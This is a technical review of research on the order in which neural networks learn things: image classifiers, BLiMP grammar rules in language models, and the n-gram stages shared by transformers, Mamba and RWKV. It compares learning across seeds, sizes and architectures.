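People can often tell which pictures networks will find easy. Meding and colleagues showed nine people pairs of ImageNet pictures, each with one picture that every network in a set classified correctly and one that every network got wrong. The participants, some of whom knew nothing about neural networks, picked the easier picture 81% of the time. In a follow-up, eight people described 300 pictures. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on pictures with a clear main subject and 37% on those without one. They averaged 61% where the object appeared normally and 34% where its position, size or angle was very odd.

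Pliushch and colleagues tried to explain the order by simpler properties that a computer can calculate, such as the number of edges in a picture or how varied its brightness is. On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, networks first agreed on plainer pictures, pictures with larger objects, and pictures in which people find the objects quickly. On a dataset of textures, busier pictures came first instead. ImageNet showed a weak tendency in the same direction as the textures, and CIFAR-10 showed hardly any. Pliushch and colleagues suggest that networks rely heavily on texture, and that Pascal differs because its objects are often off-centre with a lot of background.

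Some of their correlations are high, such as 0.88 for variation in brightness on Pascal. But they compare two curves over the course of training, in this case the level of agreement and the average brightness variation of the pictures the networks agree on. Any two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly, so the 0.88 doesn't mean that brightness variation predicts when a network will learn a given picture.

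Difficulty also depends on the rest of the dataset. Hacohen and colleagues found pictures that were easy in one dataset and hard in another. A photograph of a cat should be easier to label when the alternatives are aeroplanes and ships than when they are other kinds of cat. A learning order measured on one set of classes may not hold for another, even with the same pictures.

### Does the dataset exaggerate the agreement?

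Meding and colleagues' objection that trivial and impossible pictures inflate agreement also applies to networks with very different designs. Their 11 more varied networks included a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a heavily compressed network and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. For these networks, they classed 46.0% of the ImageNet test pictures as trivial and 11.5% as impossible. On the other 42.5%, many pairs of networks agreed little more than chance would predict.

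That is compatible with Hacohen and colleagues' correlation of 0.99, which compares averages over groups of networks rather than single networks. Suppose each network has a 50% chance of learning a certain picture by epoch 20. The picture will have a TP-agreement of about 0.5 in any two large groups of networks, so it will rank in about the same place in both, but two single networks will agree about it only half the time. Averages over groups can therefore match almost perfectly even if single networks are unpredictable on pictures of middling difficulty. The split of pictures into two groups shows that relatively few are in this state at any one epoch, but a prediction would be most useful for those few.

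Single runs are unsteady. In one of Meding and colleagues' networks, an average of 12% of the answers on ImageNet test pictures switched between right and wrong from one epoch to the next, though accuracy usually barely changed. Averaging over five runs doesn't fully remove this instability. Kwok and colleagues used such averages to divide CIFAR-10 into an easier and a harder half. When they repeated the split with another five runs, between 5% and 20% of the pictures changed halves, depending on the difficulty score used.

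Kwok and colleagues also showed that architecture causes some of the variation. They trained many networks of several ResNet and VGG designs and tested whether each picture's average difficulty differed between designs. Only a minority of pictures had scores that were independent of the model. Switching between ResNet and VGG had more effect than making a ResNet deeper, and the number of parameters had only a weak effect. The scores of the eight most sensitive pictures were enough, under most scoring methods, to identify a network as a VGG-16 or a ResNet-20 every time, while identification from the eight least sensitive pictures was no better than guessing.

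The overall correlation can still be high, because a test with 20 networks of each design can detect differences too small to move a picture far in the ranking. The sensitive pictures also tend to be harder, so a developer who uses one architecture's record to predict another's can trust it more for easy pictures than for hard ones.

### Thousands of training runs on one map

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares networks without needing a rule for when a picture counts as learned. It treats all of a network's predictions on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 as a single point. Each picture has ten probabilities that add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely, and the point lies in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Training moves the point from "ignorance", where every class has a probability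 of 0.1, towards "truth", where the correct class has a probability of 1.

To measure how far apart two networks are, Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance. With p and q as the probabilities that two networks give to each class of a picture,

distance = average over all pictures of −log Σ √(p × q), summed over the classes

If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 each, the distance between the networks for that picture is 0.11. The distance from ignorance to truth is 1.15.

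Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations with different architectures, sizes, optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes and seeds, and saved each one about 70 times, which gave 151,407 usable models. They then looked for a map with few dimensions that roughly preserves the distances between these models. Two networks halfway through training would be far apart if they were right about entirely different pictures. Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure of the distances, and 50 dimensions preserved 98%. If learning orders were unrelated, the training runs would have spread out in a much larger number of dimensions.

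The shared path is also curved. A network that took the shortest route from ignorance to truth would improve on every picture at the same rate. None of the architectures do this, and Mao and colleagues suggest the reason is that networks learn easy pictures early and confusing ones late. To support this, they built almost the same map from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of models early in training and an average of models late in training. Networks that had first learned random labels, and so started somewhere else, soon joined the same path.

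"The same path" slightly overstates the similarity. Architecture was the main source of differences. Convolutional networks formed one cluster, and fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another, which fits what Wu and colleagues found. Within each cluster, runs that had made equal progress were typically about 0.1 apart, nearly a tenth of the distance from ignorance to truth. That is about as large as the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 in the two-class example, if it occurred on every picture. The measure also averages over 50,000 pictures, so two networks could learn a few hundred of them in opposite orders and still look almost identical on the map.

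The experiment gives clearer evidence about size than the comparison with AlexNet does. A ResNet with 43.9 million parameters followed nearly the same path as one with 0.3 million, but got further along it with the same number of updates. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 showed the same pattern on ImageNet. Within one family, a small network can therefore indicate what a larger one will learn next, though the larger one will learn it in fewer updates. The small ResNet's typical error on CIFAR-10 test pictures was 17.6%, compared with 9.6% for the large one, so it gives no information about the last pictures that the large one learns. Linear models follow a similar path, which *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) attributes largely to the structure of the data and the scale of the starting weights.

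### Vision transformers and larger models

The evidence is less direct for vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. On ImageNet, Mao and colleagues compared a vision transformer with the two ResNets. Three dimensions still captured 84% of the structure, but the transformer's path was visibly separate from the ResNets' paths.

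Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, studied a related property, how quickly a network forgets a picture after first classifying it correctly. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, on two datasets, one of retinal scans and one of bird photographs, and calculated a forgetting rate for each picture. On the scans, the rates from two runs of the same architecture had a correlation of 0.45 for one architecture and 0.59 for the other, compared with 0.30 between architectures. Agreement on the bird photographs was also higher within architectures than between them.

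These figures are far below Hacohen and colleagues', partly because they compare single runs, which are noisy. A standard correction for this noise divides the correlation between architectures by the square root of the product of the correlations within each one. This gives 0.30 / √(0.45 × 0.59), or about 0.58, so noise seems to account for much of the gap but not all of it.

The remaining gap might come from pretraining rather than architecture. All the runs of one architecture began from the same pretrained weights, so they might have forgotten the same pictures because they inherited the same features. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining several copies of each architecture from different seeds.

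For larger models, there is evidence from the end of training. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, asked which pictures trained models represent in similar ways. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for a picture. Two networks may hold the same information in rotated form, so Saha and colleagues rotated each model's representations to fit a common average, then scored every picture by how closely the models agreed on it. The models included large vision transformers and large convolutional networks.

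The scores were much the same whichever group of models produced them. Pictures that different convolutional networks represented similarly were also represented similarly by different transformers, and the same held for small and large models and for models trained with and without labels. High-scoring pictures were typical, uncluttered examples of their class, and models tended to give them the same label. Groups of untrained networks produced scores almost unrelated to these, so the agreement comes from training rather than from the pictures or architectures themselves.

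## Language models and grammar: which rules are learned first

The text used to train language models has no labels for grammar rules, so researchers need a test to tell when a model has learned one. Most use BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish et al., 2019).

### The BLiMP test

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or answer questions, so the test works even on very early checkpoints.

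BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set tests one narrow rule. A program generated the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words, so many of them are odd. Guessing gives a score of 50%. Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time.

The average over all 67 sets hides large differences. A large GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, averaged 81.5%. It scored 93.3% on agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, but only 70.6% on "islands", the parts of a sentence that a question cannot reach into. (An island makes "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?" sound wrong.)

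*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, by Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, therefore describes a model at a checkpoint by all 67 accuracies, which it calls a performance vector:

pv(model, t) = (accuracy on set 1, accuracy on set 2, ..., accuracy on set 67)

Pearson's correlation between two models' score vectors is high if the models are strong and weak on the same rules, even if one model is better overall. For example, scores of 90, 70 and 50 on three rules correlate perfectly with scores of 80, 65 and 50. Two models whose vectors match at every stage of training must also be learning the rules in much the same order, even though the vectors contain no learning times.

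### Seeds, sizes and training text

Choshen and colleagues trained four copies of a tiny four-layer GPT-2 from different seeds, on about three billion words of Wikipedia and books. The copies' vectors were uncorrelated before training. By step 10,000 the correlation was very high, and it stayed high. The models still predicted text poorly at step 10,000, with a perplexity of 10.9, compared with 6.7 at step 70,000.

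They also trained a 12-layer GPT-2. They compared the two sizes at equal perplexity instead of equal steps, because models of different sizes learn at different speeds. The correlation was above 0.9 throughout training. The two sizes also tended to get the same individual pairs right, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. The lowest kappas, for two of the 67 sets, were between 0.5 and 0.6.

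The evidence across architectures is weaker. Choshen and colleagues trained versions of TransformerXL, a transformer that carries information over from earlier stretches of text. Its perplexity isn't comparable with GPT-2's because the two models use different vocabularies. The researchers compared the learning curves by eye. The curves looked broadly similar, but TransformerXL levelled off earlier and never improved on some rules.

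Choshen and colleagues then compared the tiny GPT-2 with fully trained models from other groups and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Oddly, it was most similar to an LSTM, an older, non-transformer design, and least similar to the large GPT-2. Training text doesn't seem to explain why the large GPT-2 was least similar. It had learned from web pages, while the tiny model and the LSTM had learned from Wikipedia, but it was still the least similar when they trained a tiny GPT-2 on web pages.

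Training text had some effect, which seems to be strongest early in training. Tiny models trained on web pages, film subtitles and news differed from the original more than models with different seeds did, but the difference shrank as training went on.

*Language acquisition*, by Evanson, Lakretz and King, compares learning times directly and has many more seeds. The correlation between its 48 GPT-2 runs is 0.743, lower than the correlations between performance vectors, and the way it measures learning time may partly explain the difference. Evanson and colleagues count a skill as learned when a model reaches 90% of its own final accuracy. They suspect that this relative threshold explains why verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned and a type of long-distance question was among the first.

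They also found that 95% of the skills began to improve within the first 300 steps. The models learned nearly all the skills at the same time but finished learning some sooner, so a skill that comes late in this order didn't necessarily start improving late.

In 46 of the 48 runs, the models learned agreement first in simple sentences, then in questions, then in relative clauses. Hebrew-speaking children begin to produce these structures in the same order. If the models' order were random, about eight runs would match it. But the comparison covers only three skills, and the models hadn't really learned the last one. They passed by matching the verb to the nearest noun, and did no better than chance when that noun was misleading.

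### Is there only one path?

Choshen and colleagues then argued that models learn grammar along roughly a single path and differ mainly in how far along it they are. To test this, they compared several fixed checkpoints of the 12-layer GPT-2 with the tiny model throughout its training. The correlation with a given checkpoint rose until the tiny model reached the same average accuracy, peaked above 0.9, and then fell as the tiny model improved further.

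If this is right, a model's average score is enough to predict which rules it has learned. It would also explain the tiny model's odd resemblance to the LSTM, since its best average was 67%, close to the LSTM's 69.8% and far from the large GPT-2's 81.5%.

The pattern did not hold for 5-gram models, which predict each word from counts of how often it follows the previous four. The tiny GPT-2 was not most similar to a 5-gram model when their average scores matched, and matching scores didn't guarantee a high correlation. In Warstadt and colleagues' tests, a 5-gram model scored 71.9% on which verbs can take which objects, almost as high as the LSTM's 73.2%, but it scored 47.9% on choosing between "themselves" and "herself", compared with the LSTM's 91.7%. The finding of a single path therefore applies to the neural language models tested so far, and Choshen and colleagues note that future models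 with very different built-in tendencies might learn in another order.

Choshen and colleagues found that a model using only the frequency of individual words scores 100% on seven of the 67 sets, 98.1% on another, and 0% on eight more. Sets with such extreme scores can inflate the correlation between two models, much as trivial and impossible pictures inflate agreement between image classifiers. Calculating the correlation without these sets would be a stricter test.

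### From word frequency to sentence structure

Choshen and colleagues compared the tiny GPT-2 with simpler models to find out what it relied on at each stage. At first it resembled the model that uses only word frequencies, but this resemblance soon faded. Early in training it was also closer to models that use the preceding words but ignore their order than to n-gram models, which use the order of the last few words. Later it was closer to the n-gram models. Its performance also came to depend more on the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure and less on its length.

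In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed one rule, subject-verb agreement, through similar stages. They used the PolyPythias models, with ten seeds for each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

1. At first, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", because "is" is more common. They got singular subjects right and plural ones wrong.
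2. Between about steps 128 and 512, the word just before the verb became important. The models now got "the athletes are" right, but they began to fail on phrases like "the athlete near the bikes is", where the nearest noun is plural.
3. After that, they used more of the sentence and improved on every kind of example.

The average score showed little of this, because gains on some sentences cancelled losses on others. The stages varied somewhat between seeds and were less stable in the smaller models. These stages resemble the n-gram stages that researchers have found in word prediction generally.

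Choshen and colleagues also looked for rules with similar learning curves. Rules about word forms, such as agreement, improved gradually and at similar times, reaching a median accuracy of 85%. Rules that involve both syntax and meaning stayed near 50%. Purely syntactic rules had no typical curve, so the categories linguists use only partly match the learning order.

Accuracy on some rules fell during training, in a few cases almost to zero. One of the test sets where it fell contrasts phrases like "not ever" and "probably ever". A model that relies on adjacent words does well on this set because "not ever" is the more common pair. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the tiny GPT-2 lost this advantage as it stopped behaving like an n-gram model. If a grammar rule counted as learned when the model first succeeded on it, this one would count as learned at the start of training, when the model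 had only a shortcut.

Dips also occur in Chinese. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) found that accuracy on many grammar rules fell and then recovered. Its curves are averages over 15 models of five sizes, so they don't show whether every model had the same dips.

### Rules that stay wrong

A language model can finish training without learning some grammar rules. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small version of Meta's OPT transformer on 100 million words. Early and late in training, they checked whether the correct or the incorrect sentences in each BLiMP set had the lower average perplexity.

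| Early checkpoints | Late checkpoints | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

One of the 24 sets changed from wrong to right in the last few checkpoints. The zero in the last row doesn't necessarily contradict the falling scores that Choshen and colleagues found, because Manna and colleagues' measure records only which kind of sentence scores higher overall. A set whose accuracy drops from 95% to 60% could count as right both times.

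Manna and colleagues suggest that the model goes wrong when it relies on pairs of adjacent words and those pairs favour the incorrect sentence. One set contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the incorrect "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. The error becomes apparent only at the end of the incorrect sentence, where "talk to" has no object.

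They judged that 44 of the 67 sets tested this idea fairly, and that it correctly predicted the model's early behaviour on 42 of those 44. But they made these judgements by hand, knowing the results, and had not yet built a word-pair model to check them. The experiment also used a single seed, and training might have stopped too early for some rules.

Some of the failures are due to flaws in BLiMP's test sentences. The set on verbs without objects contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to". "Gone to" is a very common phrase and "saluted" is a rare word, so a model can fail this set even if it has learned the grammar. Manna and colleagues excluded five of the 24 sets for reasons like this.

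Different models tend to fail on the same rules. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text and listed the nine test sets on which it did worst. Eight of them are among the 24 that OPT got wrong, whereas chance would give about three. Larger models can fail on them too. Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored only 49.6% on one of the nine, which tests reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, also found rules on which larger Pythia models kept preferring the incorrect sentence.

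Renduchintala and Bhatia then tested whether the models had seen too few examples. For each of the nine sets, they trained a new GPT-2 with 1% of its training text replaced by documents containing about 3,000 sentences that follow the rule. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine. On a rule about the word "only", it rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. On the reflexive pronouns, about 30 example sentences were enough to raise it from 37.2% to 72.3%, well above Llama-3 70B's accuracy. Two of the eight sets improved but stayed below 50%, and the ninth didn't improve.

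When a model learns a rule depends partly on how much evidence for it ordinary text contains, and a developer can make the model learn the rule earlier by adding examples. Less targeted changes to the training text have much less effect. Bunzeck, Duran and Zarrieß (2025), in *Do Construction Distributions Shape Formal Language Learning In German BabyLMs?*, trained German models on very different mixtures of sentence types and found almost no effect on the overall course of learning. This may be because changing the mixture of common sentence types still leaves rare constructions rare.

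*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that putting the training text in a particular order, rather than a random one, made little difference to most BLiMP scores at the end of training. However, ordering it by word frequency lowered accuracy on one set of quantifier tests by about 14 percentage points on average.

### Grammar before facts, word forms before meanings

RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in hidden words, learned grammar earlier than most facts and common sense. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained the model, tested about 62 checkpoints, and recorded when it reached 97% of its best score on each group of tests. It reached that level after 20% of training on tests of whether its internal representations encode grammar, after 36% on BLiMP, and after more than half on most tests of facts and common sense.

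RoBERTa learned few of the reasoning tasks. Its score on one task, about whether something is "always" or "never" true, was highest before training began. Much larger models have since learned to reason, so this part of the result reflects the limits of a small model from 2021.

RoBERTa still learned grammar before the other kinds of knowledge when Liu, Wang and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and when they varied the amount of text from 4 to 36 gigabytes. Learning speed and final scores changed, especially for facts, which the model learned very slowly from stories. These categories are broad, so a stable order between them is weak evidence about the order of individual facts or rules.

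Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026) asked whether models learn the forms of words before their meanings. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion. They tracked word forms by comparing the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect endings, as in "I love books." and "I love book." They tracked meanings by measuring how similar a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) was to its embedding at the end of training.

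In Pythia, the correct word forms began to gain probability by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. The embeddings began to settle only well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. The order was the same in OLMo 3, but at higher token counts. Word forms levelled off between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and embeddings at about 2 trillion.

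The test of word forms has only 32 prompts (12 for verbs, 11 for nouns and 9 for pronouns), while BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each rule. With so few prompts, a single odd phrase can look like a finding about grammar. For example, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia gave "Smiles indicate happy" a higher probability than "Smiles indicate happiness", while the 410-million, 1-billion and 12-billion versions got it right. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues treat this as a sign that learning doesn't improve steadily with size, but one prompt can't establish that. Results on single prompts also varied with the seed. Of five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, three failed a verb prompt that the other two passed.

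The measure of meaning is also indirect. It compares a word's embedding with its own final state, so the similarity must reach 1 by the end of training. This shows when embeddings stop changing, which may be much later than when the model learns to use the words correctly.

*CxMP* (2026) tests meaning more directly, using minimal pairs that depend on what a grammatical construction means. In OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, BLiMP scores reached roughly 80% by about 50 billion tokens and then rose by only one or two points. Scores on the CxMP pairs kept improving for longer.

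## Word prediction in transformers, Mamba and RWKV

Transformers learning subject-verb agreement rely first on word frequency and later on longer stretches of text. They go through the same stages when they learn to predict words of every kind, and so do Mamba and RWKV, which don't use attention.

Researchers track these stages by comparing a model's predictions with n-gram probabilities. In "The sailor tied the rope to the mast", the unigram probability of "mast" is its share of all the words in a body of text. Its bigram probability is the fraction of occurrences of "the" that are followed by "mast", and its 5-gram probability is the same fraction for "the rope to the".

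A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token in its context, and its attention heads can draw on any of them directly. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, instead fold each new token into a fixed-size summary. Mamba's rate of forgetting depends on the incoming token, while the rate in the version of RWKV tested here does not depend on the text.

### Eighteen matched models

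Published models with different architectures usually also differ in their training text and tokenizer, which makes them hard to compare. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen therefore trained 18 models for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), called Parc (for "parallel architecture"). Six are Pythia transformers with 160 million parameters, six are Mamba models with 130 million and six are RWKV models with 169 million. All 18 use the same tokenizer and were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 4,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. The six seeds are the same for each architecture, and the three models that share a seed were trained on the same text in the same order.

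Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the PolyPythia runs, and eight GPT-2 models from another project. Counting each checkpoint separately, they had 1,418 model instances.

The main test set has 77,999 words, each from a different web sentence. A model reads the sentence up to that word, and the researchers record the log probability it gives that word. None of these sentence openings occur in the models' training text, so a model can't succeed by memorizing them.

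### From word frequency to longer n-grams

For each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and those from n-grams of one to five words. In all three architectures and at every size, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, followed by those with bigrams, trigrams and longer n-grams. As the models' predictions moved closer to the longer n-grams, they moved away from the shorter ones, and large models moved further away than small ones.

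The Parc models also made similar predictions. From step 80 (about 42 million tokens) onwards, their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher at every step tested, both between seeds and between architectures.

The timing was much less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. Measuring in tokens instead of steps didn't make the timing more consistent. The models trained on OpenWebText generally reached each stage in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covered only a quarter as much text. The learning-rate schedule may be part of the reason, since these stages come early, when the learning rate is often still rising. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this warm-up may affect what researchers see in early training. Researchers could therefore use a small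 model's record to tell which kind of n-gram comes next in a larger model, but not at which step or token count.

### Separating frequency, n-grams and meaning

The peaks are hard to interpret on their own because n-gram probabilities overlap. A bigram log-probability splits into two parts:

log p(word | previous word) = log p(word) + log [p(word | previous word) / p(word)]

The first part is word frequency. The second is pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the previous word changes the word's probability. If "mast" has a probability of 0.00001 overall and 0.0001 after "the", the parts are −11.5 and +2.3, which add up to −9.2. The predictions of a model that used only word frequencies would therefore still correlate with bigram probabilities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tried to recover both parts from the internal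 states of two language models. Word frequency was the easiest to recover, and pointwise mutual information was much harder to recover than the full bigram probability.

In their second experiment, Michaelov and colleagues dealt with this overlap by fitting a linear regression at each checkpoint:

model's log-probability ≈ a × log unigram probability + b × log 5-gram probability + c × similarity + constant

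Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it, so "mast" would score highly after "sailor" and "rope". The researchers take each word's embedding from a separate program, average the embeddings of the preceding words, and compare the result with the word's own embedding. They rescale all the variables to have the same spread, so that a, b and c are comparable.

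Each coefficient measures the effect of one factor when the other two stay fixed. Suppose two words have the same 5-gram probability and are equally similar to their contexts, but one is more common overall. If a is positive, the model tends to give the more common word a higher probability.

The coefficients changed in three phases:

1. The frequency coefficient rose sharply from about zero. The similarity coefficient rose too, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero.
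2. The frequency coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose.
3. All the coefficients changed more slowly and began to settle.

The frequency coefficient never fell back to zero, so even the trained models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities justified. This bias was stronger in smaller models. Similarity kept a separate effect through most of training. The results were much the same when the researchers counted n-grams in text other than the model's training data.

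At their peak, the three factors explained 86% to 98% of the variance in each model's log-probabilities. The fit was best when a model's predictions were closest to plain word frequency, so the 98% figure describes a model that had learned very little else. The fit then fell, most of all in the largest Pythia models, but stayed above 50%. As it fell, those models improved on standard benchmarks, presumably by using information that the three factors leave out.

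### Which tokens come early, and which a model forgets

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, by Chang, Tu and Bergen, describes the early stages of five GPT-2 training runs. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". Their predictions were closest to word frequency at about that point, and then to n-grams of two, three, four and five words in turn.

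The runs had different seeds and data orders, but their predictions correlated above 0.95 after step 1,000. The predictions were most similar when they matched word frequency, became less similar until they approached the 5-gram stage, and then slowly converged again. For individual tokens, the correlation between runs was 0.84 for when a token was learned and 0.79 for how much it was forgotten, meaning how far its loss rose again after falling.

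Chang and colleagues then tested how well six features of a token and its context predict these histories. The table gives the percentage of variance explained.

| Features used | When learned | Forgetting | Fluctuation late in training | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency alone | 76.3 | 8.3 | 24.8 | 19.5 |
| Added by 5-gram probability | 0.1 | 14.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| All six features | 78.1 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 28.1 |

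Models learn frequent tokens earlier and more stably, and forget them less. A high 5-gram probability reduces forgetting even more than high frequency does. Models tend to learn tokens slightly later and less stably when they follow a long context or appear in many different contexts. Nouns are learned later than verbs and adjectives after controlling for the other features. These features leave most of the variation in forgetting unexplained, so they predict when a model will learn a token much better than whether it will forget it.

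The figure of 76.3% partly reflects how Chang and colleagues define learning. They count a token as learned when its loss first falls halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reaches. With their vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. If a token makes up 1% of all text and the model eventually gets its loss down to 2 bits, the halfway point is 8.8 bits. Predicting the token from its frequency alone gives a loss of 6.6 bits, so the token counts as learned before the model has used any context.

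Because its threshold is relative, the same rule also gives early learning times to some tokens that the models never learn. Among the tokens with the lowest 5-gram probabilities, Chang and colleagues found 122 with extremely early learning times. For 96% of these, the loss never fell more than 5% below that of random guessing.

### How much of the agreement is word frequency?

The three Parc architectures share their training text, data order and next-token prediction task. Data order can't explain the correlation of 0.93, because models with different seeds see the text in different orders and still agree that closely. Shared text is harder to rule out as an explanation, because although the Pythia models trained on a different collection and went through the same stages, two models can do that and still differ on many individual words.

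Word frequency could account for nearly all of the early agreement. Suppose the three factors explain a share R² of the variance in each of two models' predictions, both models weight the factors the same way, and the remaining variance is unrelated. The correlation between the models would then be R², so an R² of 0.93 at the frequency stage would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.93.

This explanation works less well later. If R² has fallen to 0.7 and the correlation is still 0.93, the unexplained parts of the two models' predictions must also agree, with a correlation of

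(0.93 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.77

The 0.7 is only an illustration, but any large fall in R² implies the same thing. The architectures seem to share more than frequency, 5-grams and similarity, and may share some of the grammar that limits which words can come next.

Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that both rely on word frequency would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident than the other. When they compared full probability distributions between Pythia seeds, they found that the seeds were further apart on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start.

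The test set also makes agreement more likely. Every test word is a single token in all the models' vocabularies, and Chang and colleagues found that such words vary least from run to run. The test set leaves out words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, which tend to be rarer. It also leaves out names, because the researchers excluded sentences with a capital letter anywhere but at the start. Each context is only part of one sentence, so a model rarely has to recall something from much earlier in a text.

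Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that their Mamba and RWKV models are small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so larger models or ones trained for longer might behave differently. They also tested only three architectures and n-grams of up to five words, and their similarity measure gives a word the same representation in every context. In a poster on the work, they leave open whether language models must follow this path or whether the ones tested so far just happen to.

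### Copying and other harder skills

The architectures differ most clearly in how well they recall earlier parts of a text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) separated out the tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same passage, such as a surname after a first name, leaving out pairs that were common in training. These make up 6.4% of tokens. The table compares perplexities for a transformer and RWKV from that paper with those for a transformer and Mamba from *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024). All four models trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, the collection used for Pythia.

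| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| RWKV, 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| Transformer, 1.33 billion | 7.26 | 1.74 | 8.10 |
| Mamba, 1.32 billion | 7.48 | 1.96 | 8.29 |

RWKV was slightly better than the transformer on ordinary tokens, so its disadvantage came entirely from recall. Mamba's perplexity was close to the transformer's in every column, but on a test of extracting information from documents it scored only 12.9%, while the transformer scored 73.2%. On common-sense questions, which have short contexts, Mamba and the transformer scored within one percentage point of each other.

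These results come from finished models. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) tracked the difference during training in models with 1 billion parameters, including a transformer and a purely recurrent network of a newer design than RWKV. Their overall losses were roughly equal, especially late in training. But the recurrent network's loss was consistently 0.10 to 0.20 higher on tokens that complete a repeated five-token sequence. It did better than the transformer on non-repeated content words, such as nouns and verbs. Two architectures can therefore reach the same loss with different skills, so loss is a less reliable guide to what a model has learned when the architecture changes.

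Larger Mamba models still have trouble with recall. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Mamba model a name to look up, followed by a phone book. The model only had to keep one number, so its limited memory should not have mattered, but its accuracy fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues traced the problem to the gates that control how much of each token enters Mamba's summary. Information about which entry matters takes many layers to reach the gates, and by then the model has often passed the layers where it needed to store the number.

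Transformers and Mamba also learn differently on small artificial tasks. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a transformer learned a comparison task well enough to handle examples unlike those in its training data, while a Mamba model of the same size failed on them completely. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tracked how well the answer could be read from each layer during training. On parity, which asks whether a count is odd or even, Mamba's final layer went from below 60% to above 99% in about 1,500 steps, while the transformer improved gradually over many thousands. On matching nested brackets, the transformer improved quickly, while Mamba improved layer by layer. These training curves come from a single seed, but they suggest that changing the architecture can speed up one skill and slow down another, which could change the order in which a model learns them.

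## Training the same model again with a different random seed

Developers usually train a large language model only once. The original Pythia release had one run per size because, according to *Pythia* (2023), 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computation. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained each of the five smallest models (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) nine more times with different seeds. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size and 50 in total, each with 154 checkpoints.

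### Shared phases

On the easier multiple-choice tests, accuracy stays near chance until about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and then climbs. For models of the same size, the curves for different seeds lie close together, except for two runs at 410 million parameters.

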